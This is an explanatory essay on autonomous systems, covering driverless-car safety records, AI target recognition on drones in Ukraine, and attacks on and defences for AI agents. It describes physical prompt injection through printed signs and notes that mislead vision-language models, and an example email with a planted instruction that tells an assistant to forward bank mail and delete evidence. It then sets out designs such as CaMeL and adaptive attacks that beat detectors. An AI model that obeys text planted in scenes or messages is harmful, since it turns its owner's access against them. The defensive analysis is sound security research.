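The roads, speeds and conditions a driving system is designed for are called its *operational design domain*. They limit where and when it operates, much as a fence limits a minefield or a set area limits a torpedo's search. Uber's system would start only on routes the company had mapped in advance, and it could drive at up to 45 mph. The rules excluded highways, heavy rain and snow, but allowed driving in the dark. The software enforced the route, but the operator had to judge the weather.

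Herzberg died inside those limits. A map of kerbs and crosswalks does not stop people from crossing elsewhere, and a detailed one may even encourage designers to expect pedestrians only at crosswalks.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it confined its cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a maximum speed of 25 mph. The lower speed probably improved safety more than the familiar route did. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 29 metres to stop from 45 mph but only 9 metres from 25 mph. A speed limit protects people even if the software fails to recognise them, so it is a good safeguard against omissions that nobody has thought of.

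### Learning how things move

Designers can also remove the fixed goals. A model trained on recorded traffic learns to predict an object's movement from its recent motion and surroundings, so designers don't have to specify in advance that pedestrians use crosswalks. Cruise's cars had a prediction model like this, although other parts of the software still assigned classes.

In October 2023 the model correctly predicted that the pedestrian would leave the Cruise car's lane before the car arrived. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software had also predicted paths for the two of them that were consistent with a collision. But it checked those paths only against the Cruise car's own route. It did not check whether two other road users might hit each other and one of them might land in front of the car. A trained model that doesn't rely on a list of classes can still fail to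 account for a kind of event, and events as rare as this one will hardly appear in recordings of ordinary traffic.

### How often driverless cars crash

The largest body of evidence now comes from Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle.

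The comparison counts every such crash, whoever was at fault. According to Waymo (2025), the human rates cover surface streets in the areas where its cars operate and leave out motorways. That is much fairer than using a national average, but differences remain: the company can keep its cars parked in bad weather, and the human average includes drunk drivers and old vehicles.

Waymo also reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries and 357 fewer in which airbags deployed. Together with the percentages, these figures imply about 3 serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and about 78 airbag crashes where they would have had 435. A count of 3 could easily have been higher or lower by chance, but if the human rate is correct, the true reduction in serious-injury crashes is probably between 85% and 99%.

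An outside study supports this. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, compared about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles with human driving in the same places over the same period. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile and 68% fewer crashes of all kinds. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. A good result in one city is therefore weak evidence of how the same company's cars will do in another.

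A low average can also hide a specific fault. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered 950 of its driving systems, Cruise estimated that its collision software could contribute to another crash with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles. At those rates, the chance of such a crash over 5 million miles is between 5% and 39%, so the company could easily have driven that far without discovering the fault.

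Surprises can also come from large, familiar objects that any list of vehicles would include. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* records that one of its driverless cars collided with a San Francisco city bus in March 2023, which led to another recall.

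## Drones that find targets by appearance or by description

Fortem Technologies, an American company, first wrote its drone software to help delivery drones detect and avoid other aircraft. According to Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?*, turning it into software for hunting drones took little more than changing a plus sign to a minus sign in the code. Camera-based software can be reversed in the same way, so software that recognises lorries to help a car avoid them can also steer a bomb into one. Both sides in the Ukraine war have put recognition software on drones. The target profile of such a drone is a class of things that look alike. Developers produce it by training a neural network on pictures, not by specifying limits such as the weight that triggers a mine or the length of a radar pulse.

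Jamming is the main reason armies want drones that can find targets themselves. A pilot flies a small attack drone by watching its video, and the attack usually fails if a jammer cuts the radio link before the drone arrives. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* describes constant jamming and broken connections in Ukraine. A drone that can finish an attack without its pilot avoids this problem, but how much of the attack it takes over matters a great deal.

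### Following a target or choosing one

In the simpler arrangement, the pilot selects a vehicle on the screen and the software stores its image. In each new video frame, the software finds the patch that most resembles the stored image and steers the drone to keep that patch in the centre. The software needs no information about what a tank is, and would track a cow in the same way. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) explains that such drones can stay locked onto a moving target after losing contact with the pilot, but cannot distinguish targets by themselves.

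A drone that chooses its own targets needs a trained detector. For each object in a frame, the detector produces a class, such as "tank", and a score between 0 and 1. The drone treats any score above a set threshold as a match, so its trigger covers every scene that would score above that threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false triggers but increases missed targets, as narrowing the ranges in a radar library does.

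In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) distinguish "last mile targeting" from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement, and warn that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another. This warning is useful for drones because one that follows a pilot's choice of target has only a few seconds in which it could switch to the wrong object, while one that searches for its own target has many more opportunities for error.

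Suppose a detector examines ten frames a second and wrongly reports a tank in one frame out of 10,000. The chance of at least one false match is about 0.5% over five seconds and 45% over a ten-minute search. Real errors come in clusters, because an odd-looking barn stays in view for many frames, so the true chance over the search would be lower. Designers can require several matches in a row, but a barn mistaken for a tank in one frame will probably be mistaken for one again a tenth of a second later.

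In practice, the two functions can blend. A speaker in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, an event at a Washington think tank, says target recognition on small drones mainly helps the operator recognise objects and lock on. Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator"), a report for Radio Svoboda, quotes someone delighted that the AI detects a target a kilometre away and marks it with a small square when the person may not see it at all. But a pilot who cannot make out the object has to trust the square when approving the attack. The Patriot crews of 2003 were in much the same position when a symbol on their screens showed a missile.

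### What drones did in 2025 and 2026

The best-known figure for machine vision in this war comes from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a CSIS report by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. As Breaking Defense (2025) quotes it, autonomous navigation raises the rate of successful attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. This figure measures whether drones reach their targets, not how often software picks the wrong object, because a person had normally picked the object already. Bondar found that such systems typically do not carry out the whole process of finding, selecting and attacking a target. She told Nover that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield (*In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*).

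On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched 117 small drones from lorries near air bases deep inside Russia, hitting bombers and other aircraft. The SBU said the operation combined pilots with artificial intelligence (AI), and that some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route. According to press reports, developers had trained recognition software on pictures of Soviet-built bombers at a museum in Poltava so that the drones could find the weak points of each type. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20. Neither figure shows how many hits depended on the software, so the raid can't be used to measure the software's accuracy.

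The raid was also an easy test of recognition. Parked bombers are large and stand in the open at known places, and nearly every big aircraft at a bomber base is military. Even a mediocre detector would be right most of the time there, as with the weapon in cleared traffic in the first section, but it would do far worse at a civilian airport.

Reports from 2026 describe drones that choose their own targets. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run neural networks, and unencrypted object-recognition software in the drone's wreckage. This is good evidence that the drone could classify objects in its camera images, but it is harder to establish from wreckage that no pilot took part in the final choice. Undark notes the same difficulty with a drone that may have attacked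 militia fighters by itself in Libya in 2020.

Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russia's long-range autonomous weapons, says that Ukrainian intelligence has reported both drones and cruise missiles that can search for and select targets. It points out that the American Tomahawk missile was already navigating by camera in the 1980s, comparing its view of the ground with stored pictures. But a missile that recognises a class of target can attack wherever it finds one, rather than only at a place it has pictures of. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, says the war is speeding up a race to build such weapons. Most of the detailed claims about Russian weapons come from Ukraine, which has an interest in publicising them, but they are specific enough that Bondar's statement of 2025 is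 probably out of date.

### Tyres, inflatables and printed patterns

In 2023, Russian ground crews began laying car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer-vision models struggle to recognise an aircraft from above once tyres cover its wings. The tyres break up the outline that the models have learned. This explains the practice better than observers' early guess that the tyres might be padding against drones.

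Videos of the June 2025 raid showed drones reaching bombers with tyres on them. Pilots were flying at least some of the drones, and a person can easily recognise a bomber with tyres on it, so the videos don't prove that the tyres were useless against software. The trick is unlikely to last anyway, because a developer can add pictures of tyre-covered aircraft to the training set, much as the makers of magnetic mines changed their triggers after minesweepers learned to imitate ships.

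Inflatable and wooden decoy vehicles cause false triggers. In 2022, Ukrainian officials said that wooden copies of an American rocket launcher had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. People chose those targets, so having a person check the image does not reliably protect against a good copy. A visual decoy has to look like the real vehicle, just as a decoy radar has to send the right pulses. Defenders can add a heater if the attacker also has a thermal camera, but each extra sensor the decoy has to fool makes it more expensive.

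To make a printed pattern that fools the network, a researcher can have a computer adjust it little by little until the network's score for the correct class drops sharply, even though a person still recognises the object. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala et al., 2026) cites earlier experiments in which markings on stop signs reliably fooled image classifiers.

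Whether such a pattern works usually depends on the particular network. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, used the internal workings of one open model, Qwen2.5-VL, to calculate barely visible changes to digital images. These changes misled that model in 85% to 94% of cases, but they misled another model, InternVL, at most 14% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4o hardly ever. A pattern printed on a real vehicle must also work at different distances and angles, and when it is dirty.

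Secrecy therefore gives recognition software some protection, so it is careless to leave the software unencrypted on a drone that may crash behind enemy lines. If the Russian wreckage contained the complete trained network, Ukrainian engineers could test in a laboratory how well tyres, paint and inflatables work against it.

### Why a learned class is harder to inspect

An engineer can test an entry in a radar library with pulses just inside and just outside each stored limit. An image detector has no stored limit between "tank" and "tractor" for the engineer to test. It combines the roughly 1.2 million numbers in a 640 by 640 pixel colour picture using millions of weights learned in training. Even with a readable list of class names, an engineer can't tell from the names which pictures the detector will put in each class.

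*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) adds that accuracy declines when the world changes after training. A long war changes the landscape, and armies change their uniforms. A radar library also becomes outdated, but an engineer can find what is missing by comparing a new radar's pulses with the stored ranges. Mistakes matter most when the target class consists of people, and several proposed rules would forbid using people as a target profile.

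Colijn and Podar overstate their case when they also argue that people cannot control or measure what they do not understand. Testers can measure how often a network makes mistakes without being able to explain them, and Waymo's crash record is useful evidence about cars whose software is at least as complicated. The difficulty is running enough of the right tests.

If a detector makes no mistakes on n independent test pictures, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The first section's example needed a false-trigger rate of 1 in 11,000 to match the benefit of clearing the traffic. Demonstrating that rate would take about 33,000 pictures of other objects without a mistake. The number of pictures alone should not be an obstacle. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence will use 500,000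 hours of footage from the war to train targeting models. At 25 frames a second, that is 45 billion frames.

But neighbouring frames are almost identical, so the number of independent pictures is far smaller. The calculation also assumes that the test pictures resemble what the drone will encounter. Footage of armoured vehicles on Ukrainian fields would be a poor test for a drone over a city in another country, where the tractors, buses and building sites look different.

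After thousands of tests, Fortem's DroneHunter learned to tell drones from birds, and then to tell a threat from a child's camera drone. To help make the second distinction, it warns the other aircraft with lights and sirens, and the software treats the aircraft as probably hostile if it keeps approaching. This is a sensible test, but a child who has lost control of a drone would also fail to turn it round. Because this rule can be stated in words, a critic can think of that case before it happens. When a rule exists only in a network's weights, people often discover such cases by accident. The DroneHunter normally catches its target in a net, so an error does little harm, and Fortem says that all its customers want a person to authorise the hunt.

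### Finding the police car

A *vision-language model* is a network trained on pictures and text together, so a user can show it a scene and ask about it in ordinary words. A drone with such a model does not need a separate detector for every kind of target. Its user can give it a semantic goal, such as finding a police car from a particular department or a roof where it is safe to land, and the model can use text in the scene to help identify what fits the description.

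In *CHAI* ("command hijacking against embodied AI"), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) examined how people could abuse this by putting up signs. They tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a much smaller open model, on four tasks. In an emergency landing, a simulated drone chose between a clear roof and a crowded one. DriveLM, a driving program, answered questions about camera pictures and then chose a manoeuvre. CloudTrack, a drone tracking program, looked for a Santa Cruz police car. Finally, a small real vehicle had to stop for an obstacle.

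The attackers could query the model and knew the system's instructions, but they had no access to the model's internal workings and did not tamper with the vehicle or its software. The researchers used a computer search to improve the signs on one set of pictures, then tested them on different pictures. The table gives the share of cases in which the model did what the attackers wanted, first without a sign and then with one.

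| Task | Attacker's aim | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | Choose the unsafe roof | 0% → 71.4% | 21.9% → 52.2% |
| Finding a police car | Accept a civilian car | 0% → 91.0% | 15.0% → 66.5% |
| Driving | Choose a wrong manoeuvre | 2.1% → 81.9% | 33.1% → 51.3% |
| Real vehicle, sign on the obstacle | Drive on | 4.3% → 87.8% | 17.4% → 54.3% |
| Real vehicle, sign beside the route | Drive on | 4.3% → 92.5% | 17.4% → 42.1% |

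The paper's introduction mentions a success rate of 95.5%, but no rate in its tables exceeds 92.5%. InternVL chose the attacker's manoeuvre in a third of the driving scenes even with no sign present, so many of its failures were ordinary misclassification, whereas GPT-4o was almost always right until a sign appeared.

In a further test, a simulated drone flew the whole approach while its height, angle and lighting changed. It landed on the safer roof every time when there was no sign, but a sign on the other roof led it to land on that one in 92% of runs. Because the drone had a continuous view, a single misleading picture is unlikely to explain these errors.

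The police-car result is the most awkward because the model used a sensible proxy. In the original scene, it did not confirm an unmarked police cruiser as a Santa Cruz police car because it detected no markings. When the researchers put the department's name on a civilian sports car, the model accepted it. People also identify patrol cars by their lettering, and a well-painted impostor can fool them. A person would probably have noticed that the rest of the sports car looked wrong, but telling the drone to ignore lettering would prevent it from finding a real patrol car.

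The real vehicle failed even though its camera and recognition worked. GPT-4o's written reasoning described the vehicle in front and mentioned the risk of a collision, but the model then interpreted the sign on that vehicle as "suggesting it is safe to move forward" and ordered its own vehicle to proceed. It gave a stranger's sign more weight than the obstacle carrying it. This is a physical form of prompt injection, which also affects assistants that read email.

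### Defences, and signs that a machine should obey

Burbano and colleagues did not test any defences, but they discuss filters for text, training models to resist signs, and methods with mathematical guarantees. They are sceptical of simpler fixes. A household robot could accept commands only from people it knows, but this would not work on a public street. A car that ignored all writing would also ignore a road worker's sign.

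Samarakoon and colleagues did test defences, on a simpler task. They photographed a table of plastic fruit and vegetables with a printed note beside the baskets, and asked three models which item a robot arm should pick up and where to put it, but the models did not move an arm. Misleading notes, tested in 5,400 trials, succeeded 27.0% of the time against GPT-4o, 29.4% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% against Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. Harmless notes never changed the outcome.

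Notes that resembled ordinary labels never worked, but notes disguised as orders from an authority succeeded in more than half of the trials against GPT-4o and Gemini. Both models did worst when the user spelled out the whole sorting rule, apparently because an attacker could then present a note as a replacement for that rule. Adding detail to a semantic goal may therefore make it less safe.

For each model, the success rate is roughly the chance that its reasoning mentioned the note multiplied by the chance that it then complied:

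- GPT-4o: 35.1% × 76.7% ≈ 27%
- Gemini: 52.1% × 56.4% ≈ 29%
- Qwen: 24.2% × 20.7% ≈ 5%

GPT-4o mentioned the notes less often than Gemini, but followed them more often when it did mention them. Qwen did better on both measures. A defence can therefore either hide text from the model or make the model less likely to follow it. Samarakoon and colleagues tried both.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini | Qwen |
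|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Separate check of the plan by the same model | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Covering all text before the model sees it | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Covering the text looks perfect because nothing in the test required reading. It would be useless for a robot that fetches medicine, as the researchers acknowledge. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of attacks on wearable cameras, tries to keep useful text visible by scoring each piece for suspicion and blurring only those above a threshold. That loses less information, but it adds a second trigger that can also produce false matches and misses. Moyes made the same objection to a weapon with an ambulance detector.

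Chang and colleagues build their study around this problem. Their example is a sign that tells a car to turn right. The car should obey the sign if it stands beside a roadblock and ignore it if it directs drivers to a car park. If a criminal has put the sign at the edge of a cliff, obeying it would be fatal. The words are the same each time, so a filter that checks only the words cannot get all three cases right.

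The tests covered seven models on image editing and simulated household tasks, using both helpful and misleading signs. The models mostly read the signs well but used them badly. GPT-5 followed none of the misleading signs in one comparison, but it also followed only 3.7% of the helpful ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 5.5% of the misleading signs and 45.3% of the helpful ones. Counting only successful attacks would have made GPT-5 look excellent, even though it failed to follow nearly all the helpful signs.

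In the proposed remedy, one model extracts any instructions from the scene, a second judges whether to follow the user or the sign, and a planner then decides what to do. With this remedy, GPT-5 followed 97% of the helpful signs and still none of the misleading ones, while Gemini followed 100% of the helpful signs and 0.7% of the misleading ones. DeepSeek's small model still followed only 38% of the helpful signs. These are the best results of any defence here, because they count both kinds of error, ignoring helpful signs and following misleading ones. It is less certain how well the judging model would work against an attacker who studied it and wrote signs to fool it.

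### What language models can do with a robot

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and language models have since become much better at controlling machines. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* gave models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice runs and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol with 41.

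Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal each time without knocking over a package. The models had much more trouble handling awkward objects. Together they put only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

Real robots are harder to control, but progress there is also fast. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports tests in which the robotics company XDOF used two real arms to run 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2%, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, and was the first model to tie a knot in a rope and unfold a T-shirt in that test. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that ranks robot software,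 now ranks general language models first and second, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. It adds that robots remain slow and most real-robot tasks are unsolved.

Language models can also control many kinds of robot. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers and their co-authors connected several models to a robotic arm, simulated walking robots and a real four-legged robot. They varied how much control the model had, from direct motor commands to more general instructions. A developer can therefore give the same model more or less authority, and the harm from a misleading sign will depend heavily on that decision.

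One of XDOF's 16 tasks is to follow an instruction hidden on a red sticky note. This is a useful skill for a robot because people often leave each other notes, but the task also rewards a model for finding text in a room and acting on it, the same ability that Burbano and colleagues exploited to attack GPT-4o. None of these capability tests measured whether the newer models can tell an owner's note from a stranger's.

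### Whether understanding makes a machine harder to fool

A model that takes in the whole scene can use facts that a shape detector can't, such as that bombers stand on airfields or that nobody parks a tank in a playground, so it ought to resist crude tricks better. Burbano and colleagues found some evidence for this when they tried a meaningless printed pattern in place of a sign. On the landing task, with a third model called LLaVA, a pattern covering 5.5% of the picture sent the drone to the wrong roof only 10% of the time, and one covering 64% did so only 40% of the time. The comparison with the signs is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that a pattern can't easily override a model that reasons about the rest of the scene.

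The same ability gives the attacker an easier method. An effective pattern may require a copy of the network, and a convincing inflatable tank requires a workshop, but a sign requires only a printer and some trial and error. Burbano and colleagues found that a sign's wording mattered more than its appearance, and that signs worked in several languages. GPT-4o did worse than InternVL in all of their results with signs, which they attribute to GPT-4o being better at reading text. Chang and colleagues found that models with better perception responded more to both helpful and misleading signs.

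However, models that read text better do not necessarily obey it more. Qwen complied with only a fifth of the notes it mentioned, and a separate judging step helped GPT-5 use real warnings without being misled by false ones. The vulnerability therefore depends partly on training and design, so the success rates for GPT-4o should not be used as estimates for models released two years later. Newer models may resist signs much better, but a good score on household tasks is not evidence that they do.

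While the question remains open, one simple rule would help: text in the scene may make a machine more cautious, but never less. For example, a drone could obey a sign warning of people on a roof but ignore one saying the roof is safe. This rule would have blocked the landing attack and kept the real vehicle behind its obstacle. However, anyone could halt a delivery robot with a false warning, and a car could not follow a road worker who waves it past a barrier. Stopping is usually the less harmful mistake for a ground vehicle, but a drone with a low battery cannot wait for long.

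The rule doesn't help when the drone is searching for a police car, because the lettering on the car is evidence of what the car is, not an order. A better safeguard is to require a second feature that a sign cannot supply, such as the patrol car's last radio position, much as the redesigned MCAS requires two vanes to agree. A mistaken match also does limited harm if the drone can only follow the car and report to an officer, but if it carried a warhead, a sign on the wrong car could get the driver killed.

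## Software agents restricted to fixed actions

Misleading a drone with a sign requires putting the sign where the drone will fly, but anyone who knows an email address can send text to the assistant that reads the mail. The assistant's language model receives its owner's request and the contents of each message as one stream of text. Willison, who named this kind of attack prompt injection, writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow one part of that stream and not another. Many designers therefore assume that the model will sometimes follow planted instructions, and limit what it can do next.

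### One message, three sets of permissions

Suppose an owner tells an AI assistant to "handle my inbox". One message looks like a supplier's invoice but contains an instruction at the bottom for any AI assistant to forward the past month's mail from the bank to an outside address, then delete the invoice. The assistant has to read the whole message to handle it. If it treats the planted instruction as part of its job, the damage depends on its permissions.

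| What the assistant may do | What the planted line could achieve |
|---|---|
| Use any tool, including sending, deleting, browsing and running programs | Send the bank's mail to the attacker, delete the evidence and change the owner's computer |
| File a message, send a message or add a calendar entry | Send the bank's mail to the attacker and file the invoice where the owner won't look |
| The same three actions, but send only to the owner's accountant and two colleagues | Ask the accountant for a false payment in the owner's name, or file away a real warning |

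Limiting the assistant to three actions prevents deletion and damage to the computer, but the bank's mail still leaks because sending is one of the three. Restricting email to a fixed list of three people stops that leak. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that an email to a coworker can still do harm, for example by asking them to approve something or ignore an alert. The assistant also can't answer anyone else, though answering other people is much of what the owner wanted it for.

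These limits reduce the assistant's authority, but text from any stranger can still trigger it. MCAS, by contrast, had a simple trigger but too much authority.

A vague request such as "Handle my inbox" also helps the attacker. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, planted instructions in simulated banking, messaging and travel tasks, and sorted the tasks by how much the user had left open. Some requests gave the action and every detail. Others named the action but left details such as the amount to a document, and the vaguest told the agent to do whatever a document said. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, standard attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time on the vaguest requests, against 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds.

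### Designs that limit what text can do

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

The strictest design is the action selector. Programmers write a fixed list of commands, and the model only translates the user's request into one of them. A shop's chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order, or direct the customer to the pages for changing a password or payment details. The model never receives the results of a command, so text planted in an order record cannot influence it.

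This immunity limits what the agent can do. Programmers have to foresee every useful command, and the model cannot summarise a document, search by meaning or choose a second step based on the result of the first. An inbox assistant built this way could archive mail from listed newsletters, but it could not identify who is waiting for a reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the design to a file assistant and a customer-service chatbot, but not to their email assistant.

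The other five designs let a model process more data.

| Design | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads any data | It cannot change course after reading, and planted text can still alter what a message says |
| Map-reduce | A separate model examines each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that do not split into small questions |
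| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools without seeing untrusted text, while another reads the text but has no tools | The planner works blind, and the reader's answers can still be false |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a complete program, which may call a model without tools to read text | The program must provide for every case in advance |
| Context minimisation | The system discards the user's wording after turning it into a query | The final answer cannot reflect anything the query left out |

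Map-reduce limits the damage a malicious file can do by restricting what a model can answer. To collect a month's invoices, for example, the system has a separate model check each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can cause the model to count it wrongly as an invoice, but it cannot make the agent open other files or email them to a stranger.

Researchers usually measure how much such restrictions reduce an agent's usefulness on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated workplaces and services, 70 tools and 27 attacker goals. One of its built-in defences, the tool filter, is close to a list of permitted actions drawn up for each task. The model selects the tools the task is likely to require before it reads any data, and the system disables the others. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested this filter on the banking tasks. The filter stopped every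 attack, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its tasks under attack, compared with 86.6% without a defence. Without a defence, 4.3% of the attacks succeeded. That is too many for an agent with access to a bank account, but most owners would not give up nearly three-quarters of the agent's usefulness to remove the risk.

### How CaMeL follows the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, introduced CaMeL, a code-then-execute design that also tracks where each piece of data came from. To explain it, Willison, who had proposed the dual-LLM design two years earlier, uses the example of a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

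1. A planning model, which sees only the request, writes a short program that fetches the last email, extracts an address from it and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software without any AI, runs the program line by line.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter gives the email to a second model that has no tools. This model must return something in the form of an email address.
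4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it. Because the email is untrusted, the address is too, and so is anything the program derives from it.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks a rule. Mail may go to a known, trusted address without further approval, but the user must approve any other.

Suppose the email contains planted text giving the attacker's address as Bob's. The second model may well return that address. In a plain dual-LLM design, the reminder would go to the attacker even though the plan had not changed. In CaMeL, the label makes the interpreter stop and ask the user. This works without either model detecting the attack, but it depends on someone having written a sensible rule and on the user noticing that the address is wrong.

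This design is a poor fit for a request like "Handle my inbox" because the planner must write its program before anyone knows what the mail contains. It can write one branch for newsletters, another for invitations and a third that leaves all other mail alone. The open-ended goal then becomes a fixed list of actions again, although the planner writes a new list for each request.

A planner can also write a program so flexible that it no longer restricts anything. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a task in which CaMeL had to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's instructions could again trigger any action. An attack succeeded this way after the testers switched off CaMeL's rules about data.

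### What the protection costs

Willison quotes CaMeL's developers as writing that it "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". In later tests, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks but also many harmless tasks. *Kairos* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026) ran it on all of AgentDojo, and *The LLMbda Calculus* ran it on the banking tasks.

| Test | Harmless tasks completed with an alternative | With CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL |
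|---|---|---|---|
| *Kairos*, one of three agents tested | 85.1% (the Kairos system) | 38.0% | 0.2% |
| *The LLMbda Calculus*, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% (CaMeL with its data rules off) | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| *SecureClaw* | 60.8% (the SecureClaw system) | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |

Each of these works presents a rival system, so its developers had less reason to get the best out of CaMeL. The banking test also has only 16 tasks, which makes its percentages very uncertain. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which one of CaMeL's designers co-wrote, describes CaMeL's loss of usefulness as comparatively modest. But careless set-up is unlikely to explain such similar results from three teams. Ma and colleagues, who also have a competing design, found that CaMeL was the most effective of ten defences overall but lost the most usefulness on four of five models.

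The banking test helps separate the effect of the fixed plan from that of the data rules. With the plan fixed and the rules off, one of 240 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.2. Turning the rules on stopped that attack but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. In about two-thirds of the task-attack combinations, the attacker needed a tool that no sensible plan for the task would include, so the fixed plan alone was enough to block the attack.

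Dropping the rules on this evidence would be rash, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed texts. An attacker who knew the agent had a fixed plan would try to change an address or an amount inside it, and the rules are meant to catch such changes.

The rules obstruct harmless tasks because ordinary work often requires untrusted data to reach a sensitive action. To pay a bill, for example, an agent has to take the amount and the account number from the bill. *Flowsh* (2026) applies data-flow rules to an agent that types commands. The agent completed all 18 test runs that used only trusted data, but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. In 18 of the 21 failures, the system had blocked a network request or an action that needed approval.

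Asking the user to approve such actions recovers some of this lost usefulness, but Willison warns that people who are constantly asked for approval end up agreeing to everything. Careful design can reduce the number of requests. On one set of tasks, a simple version of data-flow control produced 33.4 denied approval requests per task, compared with 2.13 for *Flowsh*.

Another remedy is to have the planner decide, before any untrusted text arrives, which untrusted data a task may use. The agent in *The LLMbda Calculus* works this way. With GPT-5.2 it completed 75% of the harmless banking tasks, and across three models the attack succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. *Environment Steering* (2026) reports that data-flow rules raised average task success on AgentDojo by 12.7% across five models and cut attack success by 23.7%. But one of the five, Kimi K2.5, was already nearly perfect without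 the rules, and they blocked some of its safe actions.

These results suggest that much of CaMeL's loss comes from its particular rules, but the developers were testing their own systems, mostly on a benchmark with short, well-defined tasks. Defences do worse on the more open-ended tasks of *AgentDyn* (2026). Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, completed about 80% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack but only 53.4% of AgentDyn's, and the share of successful attacks rose from 1.9% to 9.0%.

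CaMeL also uses more computing, though this problem looks easier to solve. In tests on 15 models, *CapLite* (2026) found that CaMeL used 93,700 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per task, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks. CapLite, a design for small models, let through none, completed about as many tasks and used 17,100 tokens per task.

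### Judging whether text looks malicious

A detector screens what an agent reads without restricting its tools. Typically, developers train a small classifier on examples of attacks and harmless text, and the system blocks anything the classifier flags. The classifier is another trigger, and it sometimes blocks harmless text or misses attacks.

Even a low miss rate is dangerous when the attacker can keep trying. If a detector catches 99% of attacks and someone sends 100 independent ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attacker who learns from each failure needs fewer attempts.

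In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers of that kind. A program proposed a text, scored the result and used the score to write a better one. More than 500 people also competed to beat the defences. The defences' developers had mostly reported attack success rates close to zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

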